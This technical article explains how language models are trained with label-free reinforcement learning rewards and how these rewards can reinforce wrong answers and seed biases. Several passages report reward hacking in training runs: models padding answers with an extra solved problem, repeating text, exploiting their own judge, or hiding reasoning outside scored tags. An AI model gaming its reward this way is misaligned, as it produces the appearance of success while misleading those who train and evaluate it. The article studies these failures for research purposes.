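# Label-free reinforcement learning for language models: how it works, and whether it amplifies the biases it starts from

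## Training without labels: what is removed and what remains

Label-free reinforcement learning methods train a language model with rewards that use no correct answers or human ratings. The model attempts a task several times. A program then scores the attempts using only the attempts themselves, for instance by how many of them agree, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. In some systems the model also writes its own tasks, starting from a small set of examples. Most of these methods date from spring 2025 or later. Nearly all published experiments use small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with about 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, many of them from Alibaba's Qwen family. These methods save people the work of supplying answers, but because nobody corrects the model's mistakes, training may strengthen whatever errors and habits the model started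 with.

### How reinforcement learning changes a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over next tokens, so two attempts at the same question usually differ. A rollout is one complete response sampled for a task. Reinforcement learning relies on differences between rollouts, because it scores each one and shifts probability toward those that scored well.

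A widely used algorithm for this is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the model produces a group of G rollouts, and each rollout i receives a reward $r_i$. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward, μ, and divides by the group's standard deviation, σ:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The result, $A_i$, is the advantage. Training raises the probability of tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in rollouts with a negative advantage. A clipping rule limits how much any single update can gain by changing a probability. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, needs a second network of comparable size to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group average instead.

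Suppose a model answers one question eight times, and six rollouts earn a reward of 1 while two earn 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each of the six gets an advantage of +0.58 and each of the two gets −1.73. If seven earn 1 and one earns 0, the one that earned 0 gets −2.65. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the advantage measures a response only against the others from the same prompt. If all eight rollouts earn the same reward, the question contributes almost nothing to the update, "however many of those rollouts were wrong", in the words of *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026).

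Most versions add a brake. The full objective is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

where x is the task, y a rollout, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model as it was before training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as they drift apart. The number β sets the strength of this KL penalty. In practice it varies a great deal. DeepSeekMath used β = 0.04 with 64 rollouts per question. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used 0.001 with 16 rollouts, and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so that the anchor moved along with the ship. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025), a later variant, drops the penalty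 to save memory. The penalty carries no information about truth in any case. It holds a model near its reference, and protects the reference model's mistakes as well as its knowledge.

### Verifiable rewards and the supply of labels

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a second model, which learns from people's comparisons of responses to predict their preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a simpler method that replaces this learned reward model with a fixed checking function. In DeepSeek-R1's training on mathematics, for example, the model puts its final answer in a box and a rule compares it with the known answer. For programming, a compiler runs the code against prepared tests. A smaller rule rewards the required layout. Trained with these rewards alone, DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved from 15.6%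 to 77.9% on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition.

Every mathematics question in such a run needs a known correct answer. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) give two reasons why these answers are scarce. Expert annotation is expensive and hard to scale, and human judgement may no longer provide useful information once a model approaches or passes human level in a field. Existing labels also contain errors. DeepSeekMath reports that roughly 20% of the annotations are wrong even in PRM800K, a carefully annotated collection of human judgements on mathematical reasoning, and that training algorithms nonetheless rely completely on the reward.

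Label-free methods therefore change the source of errors in a signal that was already imperfect. An annotator's careless mistake has little to do with the habits of the model in training, whereas a pseudo-label, an answer the system treats as correct although nobody has checked it, comes from those habits. If the six agreeing rollouts in the earlier group of eight share a wrong answer and the other two are right, true labels give each correct rollout an advantage of +1.73. With a majority-vote reward, which gives 1 to rollouts with the most common final answer and 0 to the others, each correct rollout gets −1.73. The algorithm is the same in both cases and pushes equally hard, but in opposite directions.

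### What a loop without labels still inherits

Removing the labels leaves a good deal of outside influence in place, beginning with the starting model. Training can only reinforce rollouts that this model, or a slightly altered version of it, already produces. An early hint of how much this matters comes from DeepSeekMath, in which reinforcement learning made a 7-billion-parameter model's most common answer correct more often but did not improve the chance that at least one of several samples was correct. The DeepSeek team concluded that training had seemingly made the model favour correct responses it could already produce. This is sharpening, which means moving probability onto outputs a model already favours. The result came from one model on two mathematics benchmarks, and the team suspected that its narrow choice of questions and plain sampling method were partly responsible. The reward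 in that run used correct answers, so sharpening can also happen in training with labels. The starting model can matter more than the reward. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) reports a finding that random and even incorrect rewards can work as well as correct ones for some models, such as Qwen2.5-Math.

When a model grades its own work, its gaps affect both the answers and the grades. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that self-correction gets worse when the critic has the same blind spots as the writer. The survey covers written feedback, much of it given without any retraining, but label-free training has the same problem.

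Removing labels also leaves the seed data, the small set of tasks or examples from which a self-training loop starts. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had a model write new tasks, starting from 175 that they and their labmates had written by hand. Each prompt showed the model eight example tasks, six from the human set and two from its own earlier output, so the seeds kept influencing the process long after the first round. Wang and colleagues observed that coding tasks in the prompt make further coding tasks more likely. *REFINE-AF* (2025) used the same 175 examples to start a reinforcement-learning pipeline for Llama 2 and Mistral models, so one laboratory's view of which tasks were interesting influenced other researchers' work years later. A loop that takes its questions from an existing benchmark and ignores the answers similarly depends on the choices of whoever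 selected the questions.

Finally, a rule has to find the answer in each rollout and decide whether two answers match. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, located answers by searching for the words "The answer is". If the rule treats 0.5 and 1/2 as different answers, the correct answer can lose the vote even when most rollouts reach it. Mathematics has tidy answer formats, but many general tasks offer no suitable basis for voting, as He, Zuo and colleagues point out in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026). Models also learn to exploit the rule. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) describes models that jump to the tagged answer without detailed reasoning, or put their reasoning outside the required tags. Those models were trained with correct answers available, so the weakness is in the scoring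 rule and removing the labels does not fix it.

### Three meanings of bias

Writers on self-training use the word "bias" for three different things, and evidence about one is often no evidence about the others.

Reward error is a systematic mismatch between the reward and the truth, in which the same kind of wrong answer repeatedly earns a reward. These errors add up over many updates, whereas scattered mistakes tend to cancel out. The usual measure is reward accuracy, the share of label-free rewards that agree with rewards based on the true answer, but it doesn't show whether the remaining errors are systematic.

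Task skew is a lopsided range of tasks. A training loop could score every answer correctly and still train the model almost entirely on shopping sums. Wang and colleagues found a small case of this when they asked GPT-3 to invent examples for a grammar-checking task. It usually wrote grammatical sentences, which left few errors to detect, so they had to make it choose the label first and then write the sentence. The mix of tasks can also shift between the seeds and the generated set. Classification tasks made up 25 of their 175 seeds (14%) but, by GPT-3's own sorting, 22% of the roughly 52,000 generated instructions.

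Social and behavioural leanings are the model's stereotypes, its tendency to flatter, and its preference for one language or one kind of opinion. They need not affect accuracy. A model could solve every word problem correctly while making the nurse a woman in each one, and a reward that checks only the number would not penalise it. Wang and colleagues raised the concern that their iterative procedure might amplify social biases, and left it for future work. Amplification here means that a bias or trait measures higher after training than at the start of the loop, so a bias that stays at the same level has been preserved but not amplified.

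A spurious pattern can contribute to any of these. Such a pattern is a feature that goes with high reward, or with a given answer, but does not make an answer right. A pupil who notices that the longest option in a multiple-choice test is usually correct can score well for a while without knowing the subject. Length also causes problems for language models, as does the order in which a judge sees two responses. When DeepSeek-AI used a model to judge pairs of responses for DeepSeek-R1, it ran each comparison four times with the order assigned at random, and kept preferred and rejected responses to comparable lengths across the data set.

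### From pseudo-labels to label-free reinforcement learning

Researchers trained networks on their own guesses before today's language models existed. In *Pseudo-Label*, Lee (2013) trained a classifier of handwritten digits on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones, using the network's most probable class for each unlabelled image as its true label. With 100 labelled images, this cut the error rate from 21.89% to 16.15%. Lee argued that the method in effect rewards confident predictions, which makes it a precursor of the confidence rewards of 2025. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) examined confirmation bias, a failure in which the network fits its own incorrect labels, grows more confident in them and then resists change. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, blending pairs of images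 and their labels cut the error from 11.40% to 7.16% when 4,000 images had true labels. With 500 true labels, blending left the error at 32.10%, and Arazo and colleagues added a minimum number of correctly labelled images to every training batch.

Language models brought a new source of pseudo-labels. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) showed that sampling several lines of reasoning and taking the most common answer improves accuracy, and suggested training on the results. Huang and colleagues did so later that year with PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, far more than the models in most later experiments. They sampled 32 solutions per question, kept those that reached the majority answer and fine-tuned the model to imitate them. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 74.4% to 82.1%, with voting at test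 time both before and after training. They noted that the majority answer is "not necessarily a correct answer", but explained that on GSM8K, wrong majority answers tended to have fewer solutions behind them and so added fewer bad solutions to the training data. This pattern need not hold for other models or questions.

Self-Instruct followed in December 2022 and had the model generate the tasks as well as the answers. An expert checked 200 of the generated examples and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task but only 58% of the outputs were acceptable. Despite these errors, training on the generated data raised GPT-3's score from 6.8 to 39.9 on a measure of word overlap with reference answers. GPT-3 had mostly produced irrelevant and repetitive text before this training, so it could improve a lot by learning the form of a reply, which flawed examples can teach.

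In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had the model grade its own responses. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of judging responses. The model then wrote four responses to each new prompt and scored them out of five, and training moved it toward its highest-scored response and away from its lowest. Over three iterations, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as judge, rose from 9.94% to 15.38% and then 20.44%. Its mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve, so Yuan and colleagues inferred that the method mainly helps a model make better use of its existing knowledge.

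*Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning* (2025) places these experiments in the same lineage as TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning), which Yuxin Zuo and colleagues published in spring 2025. Huang and colleagues had used the majority vote to pick examples for the model to imitate. TTRL used it as a reward, so training also lowered the probability of minority answers. Many variants followed within months. Some reward agreement, others reward confidence, and a few pair a proposer that writes tasks with a solver that answers them. A table by He and colleagues lists fifteen named methods from 2025 alone. By definition, none of their rewards uses the true labels that Lee and Arazo had included throughout training.

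## How a model computes its own reward

GRPO uses one reward per rollout, and its update works the same way whatever the source of that reward. Label-free methods compute the reward from the final answers in a group of rollouts, from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, or from a judgment of the finished text. Each method rewards a signal that usually accompanies a correct answer, so a model can learn to produce that signal even when its answer is wrong.

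### Majority vote

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, sampled 64 responses to each question, extracted a final answer $a_i$ from each, and took the most frequent answer $\hat{a}$ as the pseudo-label. The reward is then

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_i = \hat{a} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

All 64 responses counted in the vote, but only 32 went into the GRPO update, which reduced the computation needed. The "majority" answer is the one with the most votes, even if it has no more than half. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B directly on benchmark questions without using the answers, and its score on AIME 2024 rose from 12.9% to 40.2%.

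The method assumes that correct attempts agree with one another while incorrect ones give different answers, but incorrect attempts sometimes agree too. *Free Energy-Driven Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Advantage Shaping for Unsupervised Reasoning* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a problem that asks for the whole number n from 0 to 17 that differs from −11213141 by a multiple of 18. Dividing 11213141 by 18 leaves a remainder of 5, so the correct answer is 18 − 5 = 13, but the most common answer is 4. One tempting shortcut, subtracting the digit sum of 14 from 18, gives 4. A number and its digit sum always have the same remainder when divided by 9, but not always when divided by 18, and several attempts could easily make this mistake.

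Suppose five of eight rollouts answer "4", two answer "13" and one answers "7". The vote picks "4", so those five rollouts get a reward of 1 and the other three get 0. The mean reward is 5/8 = 0.625 and the standard deviation is √(0.625 × 0.375) = 0.484. Each "4" gets an advantage of (1 − 0.625)/0.484 = +0.77, and every other rollout gets (0 − 0.625)/0.484 = −1.29.

| Final answer | Rollouts | Vote reward | Advantage from the vote | Advantage from true labels |
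|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (wrong) | 5 | 1 | +0.77 | −0.58 |
| 13 (correct) | 2 | 0 | −1.29 | +1.73 |
| 7 (wrong) | 1 | 0 | −1.29 | −0.58 |

Seven of the eight rewards differ from what the true answer would give, so the reward accuracy is 12.5%. GRPO also penalizes each correct rollout more strongly than it reinforces each wrong "4", because advantages are larger in magnitude for whichever group, rewarded or unrewarded, has fewer rollouts. The model is then more likely to answer "4" in the next vote on this question.

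Zuo and colleagues argue that such cases do less harm than one might expect, because a wrong pseudo-label still gives the correct reward of 0 to every wrong answer that differs from it. They call this effect a "Lucky Hit". When they began training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, the vote found the right answer for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. The model's mistakes were so varied that its most frequent answer accounted for just 16.6% of responses. When the label is wrong, the only responses with wrong rewards are those that match the label and those that are correct. The correct responses cannot outnumber those that match the label, because the label is the most frequent answer. If that answer makes up 16.6% of responses, at least two-thirds of the rewards are therefore right.

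Reward accuracy can still make an update look better than it is. If "4" instead appears twice, "13" once, and the other five rollouts give five different wrong answers, reward accuracy rises to 62.5%. Each "4" now gets +1.73, while the correct "13" gets −0.58, the same as the five other wrong answers. The update discourages those five errors, but it also discourages the correct answer and encourages only the incorrect "4". The 37% is therefore a better guide than the 92% to which answer gains probability.

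Voting also fails when the correct answer never appears. In *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning*, Roy, Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues (2025) found that early groups of rollouts from Qwen2.5-0.5B often contained no correct response. Training with TTRL lowered that model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 23.4% to zero, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 58.2% to 73.6%. Their modified version skips any question on which no two rollouts agree, which would not change the example above. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers still lack a formal framework for predicting when majority-vote labels are reliable.

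A model can game a vote-based reward by giving the same stock answer, such as "0", to every question. It would earn the maximum reward every time, and because identical rewards produce no update, training would not change the behavior.

Several variants change where the votes come from. Co-Reward, which He and colleagues list in a table of these rewards, also takes a vote on a rephrased version of the question and adds a second reward for matching that result. RLCCF pools the votes of several models and gives more weight to models whose own answers agree. Rephrasing can expose an answer that depends on wording, but it would not expose a mistaken shortcut such as the digit sum. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) warns that voting can amplify noise when agreement is weak. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that a vote reduces dozens of responses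 to one winner and discards correct minority answers. It supports this with a theorem that a vote reward carries no more information about correctness than the responses themselves. That bound holds for any reward, so the case against voting depends on the correct minority answers it discards.

### Agreement by meaning

A softer form of voting gives every answer partial credit according to its popularity. This is the method of Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, who call it entropy-minimised policy optimisation, or EMPO. It sorts G responses into clusters, placing two responses together if each implies the other. A response in cluster $c_j$ earns that cluster's share of the group:

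$$r_i = p(c_j) = \frac{|c_j|}{G}$$

In the eight-rollout example, each "4" receives a reward of 0.625, each "13" receives 0.25 and the "7" receives 0.125. GRPO's normalisation turns these into advantages of +0.76, −1.07 and −1.68. The correct answer, "13", is penalised slightly less than under a plain vote and less than the "7", but the update still reinforces the wrong answer, "4", almost as strongly.

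Rewarding popular meanings lowers the group's semantic entropy, a measure of how widely its answers spread:

$$H = -\sum_j p(c_j) \log p(c_j)$$

The entropy is zero when all responses mean the same thing and greatest when no two do. Zhang and colleagues chose it because earlier research had found that models tend to be less accurate when their answers vary more in meaning. They also warned that a model could exploit the reward by settling on frequent wrong answers without careful reasoning. As a precaution, EMPO sets a lower and an upper entropy threshold to exclude questions where nearly all the model's answers already agree and questions where it is mostly guessing. With natural logarithms, the example's entropy is 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2.08. The filter is designed to keep questions with this moderate level of uncertainty, even though the most common answer here is wrong.

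For mathematics, Zhang and colleagues formed the clusters with simple text-matching rules. Freely worded answers need a more flexible method, such as a small language model used to check whether two responses mean the same thing. This lets EMPO handle a physics question answered in a sentence, which matching identical strings cannot. But eight essays on the causes of a war would probably form eight clusters of one, each with a reward of 1/8, so the model would learn nothing from them.

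Voting and clustering both need answers that a program can compare, but a letter of advice or a poem has no short final answer to compare. Confidence rewards don't need this comparison because they use next-token probabilities, which a language model computes for any text it writes.

### Confidence in the model's own words

Confidence rewards differ in how they turn those probabilities into one score. The table below follows the formulas that He and colleagues collected. In it, a response has T tokens, $p_t$ is the model's probability distribution at position t, $y_t$ is the token the model wrote there, and U is the uniform distribution, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability.

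| Reward | Methods that use it | Score for one response |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | Intuitor | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \,\Vert\, p_t)$ |
| Token entropy | EM-RL, RENT | $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p_t)$ |
| Average log-probability | EM-RL | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log p_t(y_t)$ |
| Probability | RLSC | $\prod_t p_t(y_t)$ |
| Top-two gap | RLSF | Largest minus second-largest probability, over the answer's tokens |

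These methods assume that a model tends to be surer when it is right. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) built Intuitor on the observation that language models show less confidence on unfamiliar tasks. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), entropy methods also assume that instruction-tuned models already have reasoning abilities, and that concentrating probability on their most confident outputs can bring these abilities out.

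Self-certainty measures how far each next-token distribution lies from uniform. Written out for a vocabulary V, it is

$$-\frac{1}{T\,|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j \in V} \log\left(|V|\; p_t(j)\right)$$

The inner sum gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, including those the model would almost never write, so self-certainty depends heavily on how little probability the model gives to unlikely tokens. With a vocabulary of four tokens, a model that gives one token 90% and splits the rest evenly has a self-certainty of 1.19. A model that gives two tokens 49% each and the other two 1% each scores higher, at 1.27, even though it is evenly split between its top two choices. Entropy, where lower means more confident, ranks the first model as more confident, at 0.43 against 0.79. The gap between the top two probabilities gives the same ranking, at 0.87 against zero. Training a model to be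 more confident by one of these measures therefore need not make it more confident by the others.

Intuitor replaces the reward in GRPO with self-certainty and leaves the rest of the formula unchanged. Training Qwen2.5-3B this way on the questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems, raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 54.4% to 61.2%. Self-certainty is continuous, so two rollouts almost never tie. A vote provides no training signal once all rollouts agree, but self-certainty still ranks them, even when all are right or all are wrong. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, so tiny differences in confidence can produce advantages as large as those from big differences. In the eight-rollout example, a digit-sum argument for "4" that the model generated with high confidence could outrank a correct division generated with less confidence, however few rollouts reached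 "4".

A model can raise a reward that averages over tokens by adding easy text. Zhao and colleagues saw this when they used a frozen copy of the starting model to compute self-certainty. Around the hundredth update, the model in training began to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. Response length rose sharply and accuracy collapsed. Training stayed stable when the current version of the model computed self-certainty instead, and Zhao and colleagues concluded that scoring with the current version prevents such exploitation.

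In larger runs by Zhao and colleagues, using the current model as scorer may have closed off one way of gaming the reward, but it did not remove the incentive to write extra text. Even before training, Qwen2.5-7B tended to solve the given problem and then start on an unrelated one. Under the original settings, this habit grew stronger during training. The researchers restored stability with a simpler prompt, a lower learning rate and more rollouts per question. They also report that incomplete questions can make a model more confident in writing its own problem-like text than in answering.

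Entropy rewards favour repetition because a model that has written the same phrase several times can predict the next copy almost perfectly. Zhao and colleagues used a token-entropy reward to train Qwen2.5-1.5B, which already produced some repetitive text, and it ended up writing the same character whatever the prompt. The average log-probability, which He and colleagues list as "trajectory-level entropy", has a similar flaw. They explain that a model can raise any such average by padding its response with predictable tokens.

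The plain probability of a response has the opposite bias. It is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so each extra token lowers it. Ten tokens at 90% each have a joint probability of 0.35, while 200 tokens at 99% each have one of 0.13, even though each token in the longer response is more probable. Zhao and colleagues tested the logarithm of this probability as a reward on Qwen2.5-3B, and both length and accuracy dropped quickly. Dividing the logarithm by length gives the longer response in the example above the higher score, and in a test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, this averaged reward encouraged overlong responses.

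Some newer methods try to score free text without relying on a single average. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) questions whether optimising mean self-certainty produces lasting gains. Its method sorts each response's token scores by certainty, compares responses level by level, and turns the comparisons into a reward of 0 or 1, without extracting a final answer. But it still measures certainty about wording, and most tokens in free text concern phrasing and grammar rather than facts.

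### The model as its own judge

A more direct approach is to ask the model whether its response is correct. Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 2 to do this using model-written examples of judging whose scores agreed with human rankings. Without such examples, He and colleagues tried self-judging on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 3, 4 and 25 can reach 97 with 25 × 4 − 3. Finding this expression takes some search, but checking it takes one line of arithmetic. Self-judging relies on this difference, assuming that a model that often fails to produce a correct answer may still recognise one.

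He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 such puzzles. The model wrote a solution, then judged it in response to a second prompt, and its yes-or-no verdict became the reward. The model can game this reward with any response that the judge wrongly accepts. Reward accuracy fell around step 200 as the model began to exploit its judge, then recovered and settled above 50%, while the share of correct solutions kept rising.

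With the 1.7B base model, the result depended on the wording of the judging prompt, and only one of the two prompts worked. Both worked with the instruction-tuned version. He et al. class self-verification as an external reward because it relies on arithmetic being easy to check. But the model still has to do the checking, and the Countdown result is not evidence that it could judge a historical claim it already has wrong.

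### Likelihood under a second model

A second model can do the scoring without giving a verdict. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, pass each response to a frozen verifier, usually from a different model family, and measure how predictable the verifier finds the text. If the verifier $\pi_\phi$ splits the response to prompt x into tokens $z_1, \dots, z_S$, the reward for the whole response is

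$$r(y) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \log \pi_\phi(z_s \mid x, z_{<s})$$

Cross-Model Entropy is the same quantity with the sign reversed, so lower entropy means a higher reward. The formula resembles the average log-probability in the earlier table, except that the probabilities come from a different model. The method therefore assumes that text is probably good if another capable model assigns it high probability. It doesn't require an extracted answer, so it works on open-ended requests.

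Gorbett and Shirazi mainly score each token separately, so training can target the exact place where a response goes wrong. In one of their examples, a thoughtful answer has an average surprise of 0.6, while an empty one averages 3.4, with a spike where its tautology begins. Models from different families may split words into different tokens, so the method divides each verifier token's score evenly among its characters. If the writer splits "unhappiness" into "un" and "happiness" while the verifier splits it into "unhappi" and "ness", then "un" receives two-sevenths of the score for "unhappi".

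An identity in the paper shows what this reward pursues. For the total log-probability of a response, before dividing by length,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \pi_\phi(y \mid x)\right] = -H(\pi_\theta) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_\phi)$$

Raising the left side pulls the model being trained, $\pi_\theta$, toward the verifier and makes the trained model's output less varied. In the limit, the model would answer each prompt only with the response to which the verifier assigns the highest probability. Gorbett and Shirazi accordingly describe their method as a form of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, and acknowledge a risk of drift toward the verifier's style. They saw no such drift in their short runs. They also argue that a KL penalty toward the reference model limits it, although their listed training settings set the strength of that penalty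 to zero.

Using a second model makes it harder for the first to increase its reward just by being consistent with itself, but fluent false statements can still score well. Before training with Cross-Model Entropy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct answered a question about the capital of Australia with a single correct sentence. After training, it still named Canberra but added three false claims: that Canberra is the country's largest city, lies on the northern coast and has over 3 million people. The reward measures how predictable the wording is, and encyclopaedic text can be highly predictable even when its facts are wrong.

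### Checks outside the model

In some tasks, answers can be checked without a label or a model's judgment. For example, the Python expression `-11213141 % 18` returns 13. If that result replaced the vote in the eight-rollout example, each correct rollout would get +1.73 and each incorrect one −0.58, just as with true labels. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a tool to correct the consensus before a wrong majority answer, which it calls "false-popular", is rewarded.

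He and colleagues describe similar checks in several fields. A program can test a proposed integral by evaluating it numerically at sample points. A proof assistant such as Lean can verify a proof in seconds even if it took a mathematician weeks to find. A model can also earn a reward for correctly predicting the next words of a document that someone else wrote. Unlike a vote or a confidence score, these checks do not change when the model is updated.

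Running code counts as an outside check only if the result is compared with an outside standard. Huang, Shi and colleagues also trained a model to write database queries, and treated two queries as the same answer if they returned the same results. This allows differently worded queries to match, but the reward still depends on which result was most common, so five queries with the same mistake would beat two correct ones. Even a true outside check tests only what it is given. If a model misreads a word problem and writes a program for the wrong calculation, Python will carry out that calculation correctly, and running the program won't reveal the misreading.

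## How a model writes its own tasks from seed data

Training with label-free rewards doesn't require answers, but it still requires questions. TTRL took its questions from existing benchmarks. In other systems, a proposer writes the questions and a solver answers them, and one model may do both. Some of these systems start from a few hundred human-written examples, others from little more than a prompt. Either way, the early tasks can shape the later ones, because the model trains on tasks it has written and often sees them again as examples.

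### SeRL, step by step

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) designed *SeRL*, a training loop for fields with little data, such as clinical diagnosis and aerospace engineering. They tested it mainly on mathematics. To simulate a shortage of data, they gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct only 500 problems from the MATH training set, spread evenly over its difficulty levels. The loop uses the text of these seed problems but not their answers.

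The choice of seeds affects the loop from the start. All 500 seeds are competition problems with a short final answer, and Fang and colleagues want the generated problems to follow the same distribution. A topic missing from the seeds can appear later only if the model introduces it unprompted.

At each training step, the model gets a prompt that casts it as a mathematics teacher, lists eight example problems and leaves the ninth blank. Two of the examples are seeds, and the model wrote the other six earlier. (Self-Instruct used six seeds and two model-written examples.) The model can copy topics, phrasing and typical numbers directly from the two seeds. It can also pick up these features indirectly from the other six examples, since it wrote them from prompts that also contained seeds. Those six also reflect the model's own habits. If every prompt produced one usable problem, each seed would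 appear as an example about 30 times in a pass of 7,500 problems.

A screening stage then discards near-copies, problems of unsuitable length, problems that mention pictures or graphs, and problems on which the model's answers agree too much or too little. The remaining problems join the pool of examples, so any bias in the screening also affects later prompts.

The model answers each of 16 new problems 16 times. A majority vote determines the rewards, with ties going to the shorter answer. The training algorithm, Reinforce++, resembles GRPO but compares each rollout with the rollouts for all 16 problems, not just those for the same problem. After each update, the model writes 16 more problems, and this repeats for about 470 steps per pass. SeRL doesn't reward the model for writing good problems, but the same parameters write and answer them, so training on the answers also changes how the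 model writes problems. A wrong method that wins votes on seed-like problems could affect which problems the model writes next, although Fang and colleagues did not look for this effect.

The researchers compared Llama's generated problems with the seeds. The seeds averaged 78 tokens, with a standard deviation of 106. The generated problems averaged 57 tokens in the first pass, with a standard deviation of 27, and 60 and 59 tokens in the next two passes. Fang and colleagues call the lengths comparable, and the averages are fairly close, but the smaller spread means that most of the very long problems had gone, probably in part because the screening removes anything over 150 words. Most generated problems also shared little wording with any seed, which rules out wholesale copying, but they could still rely on the same methods. For example, a problem about two trains and one about two taps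 can need the same equation without having a sentence in common.

On mathematics benchmarks, SeRL performed nearly as well as training with labels. Fang and colleagues warn that loops of this kind "may propagate or even amplify biases present in the initial seed data", but none of their experiments tracks such a bias.

### How proposers earn their reward

Other systems also train the model to write better questions, which requires a way to score them. The solver learns nothing from questions it always gets right, but rewarding questions only when the solver fails would encourage impossible or garbled ones. Most of these systems therefore give the proposer a higher reward for questions that the solver gets right only some of the time.

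In R-Zero (2025), a challenger and a solver start from the same model and take turns training. Nobody supplies answers, so the method estimates a question's difficulty from how often the solver's own answers agree. *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a challenger reward that favours questions on which about 50% of the solver's answers agree, with a deduction for repetition. The solver then trains on questions from the middle of the difficulty range, treating its most common answer to each as correct.

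Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, use a simpler rule. If m of the solver's N answers match the most common one, the proposer's reward is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } 1 < m < N \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

so it earns nothing when all the answers agree or all differ. The only input is a prompt that names a topic, such as three-digit arithmetic, and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct plays both roles. In the arithmetic run the proposer began with 563 + 247 − 189. By step 10 it wrote 673 − 145 + 98 × 2 ÷ 7, and by step 20 it wrote 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. Chen and colleagues present this as a gradual rise in difficulty. But the last problem has no whole-number answer (it comes to 235.692…), so solvers that round differently could disagree, and the proposer could earn its reward for untidy decimals instead of harder reasoning.

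A more serious weakness of agreement is that a proposer can earn rewards by finding questions whose most common answer is wrong, and the solver then learns that answer from the vote. Suppose a proposer had written the earlier question about remainders, on which five of eight rollouts gave the wrong answer "4" and two gave the correct "13". Agreement is 62.5%, so the rule in Self-Questioning Language Models gives the full reward, and R-Zero's rule would also give a fairly high one. Both rewards would be the same if "4" were correct.

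Chen and colleagues considered having the proposer also supply the answer. They decided against it for arithmetic and algebra because the proposer and solver start from the same model, so there is no reason to trust one over the other. For programming, where checking is often easier than solving, the proposer writes five unit tests with each problem. The solver's reward is the fraction of tests its program passes, and the proposer gets a reward of 1 if the program passes some but not all of them. A faulty test can make a problem look hard, because a correct program will pass the other four tests and fail that one.

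Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, let Python produce the answers. The proposer writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. A task is valid if the program runs without error, uses no forbidden packages and gives the same output twice. The solver then has to predict the output, find an input that leads to a given output, or write a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs. Python checks the result. If $\bar{r}$ is the solver's average success rate, the proposer's reward is

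$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 1 - \bar{r} & \text{if } 0 < \bar{r} < 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

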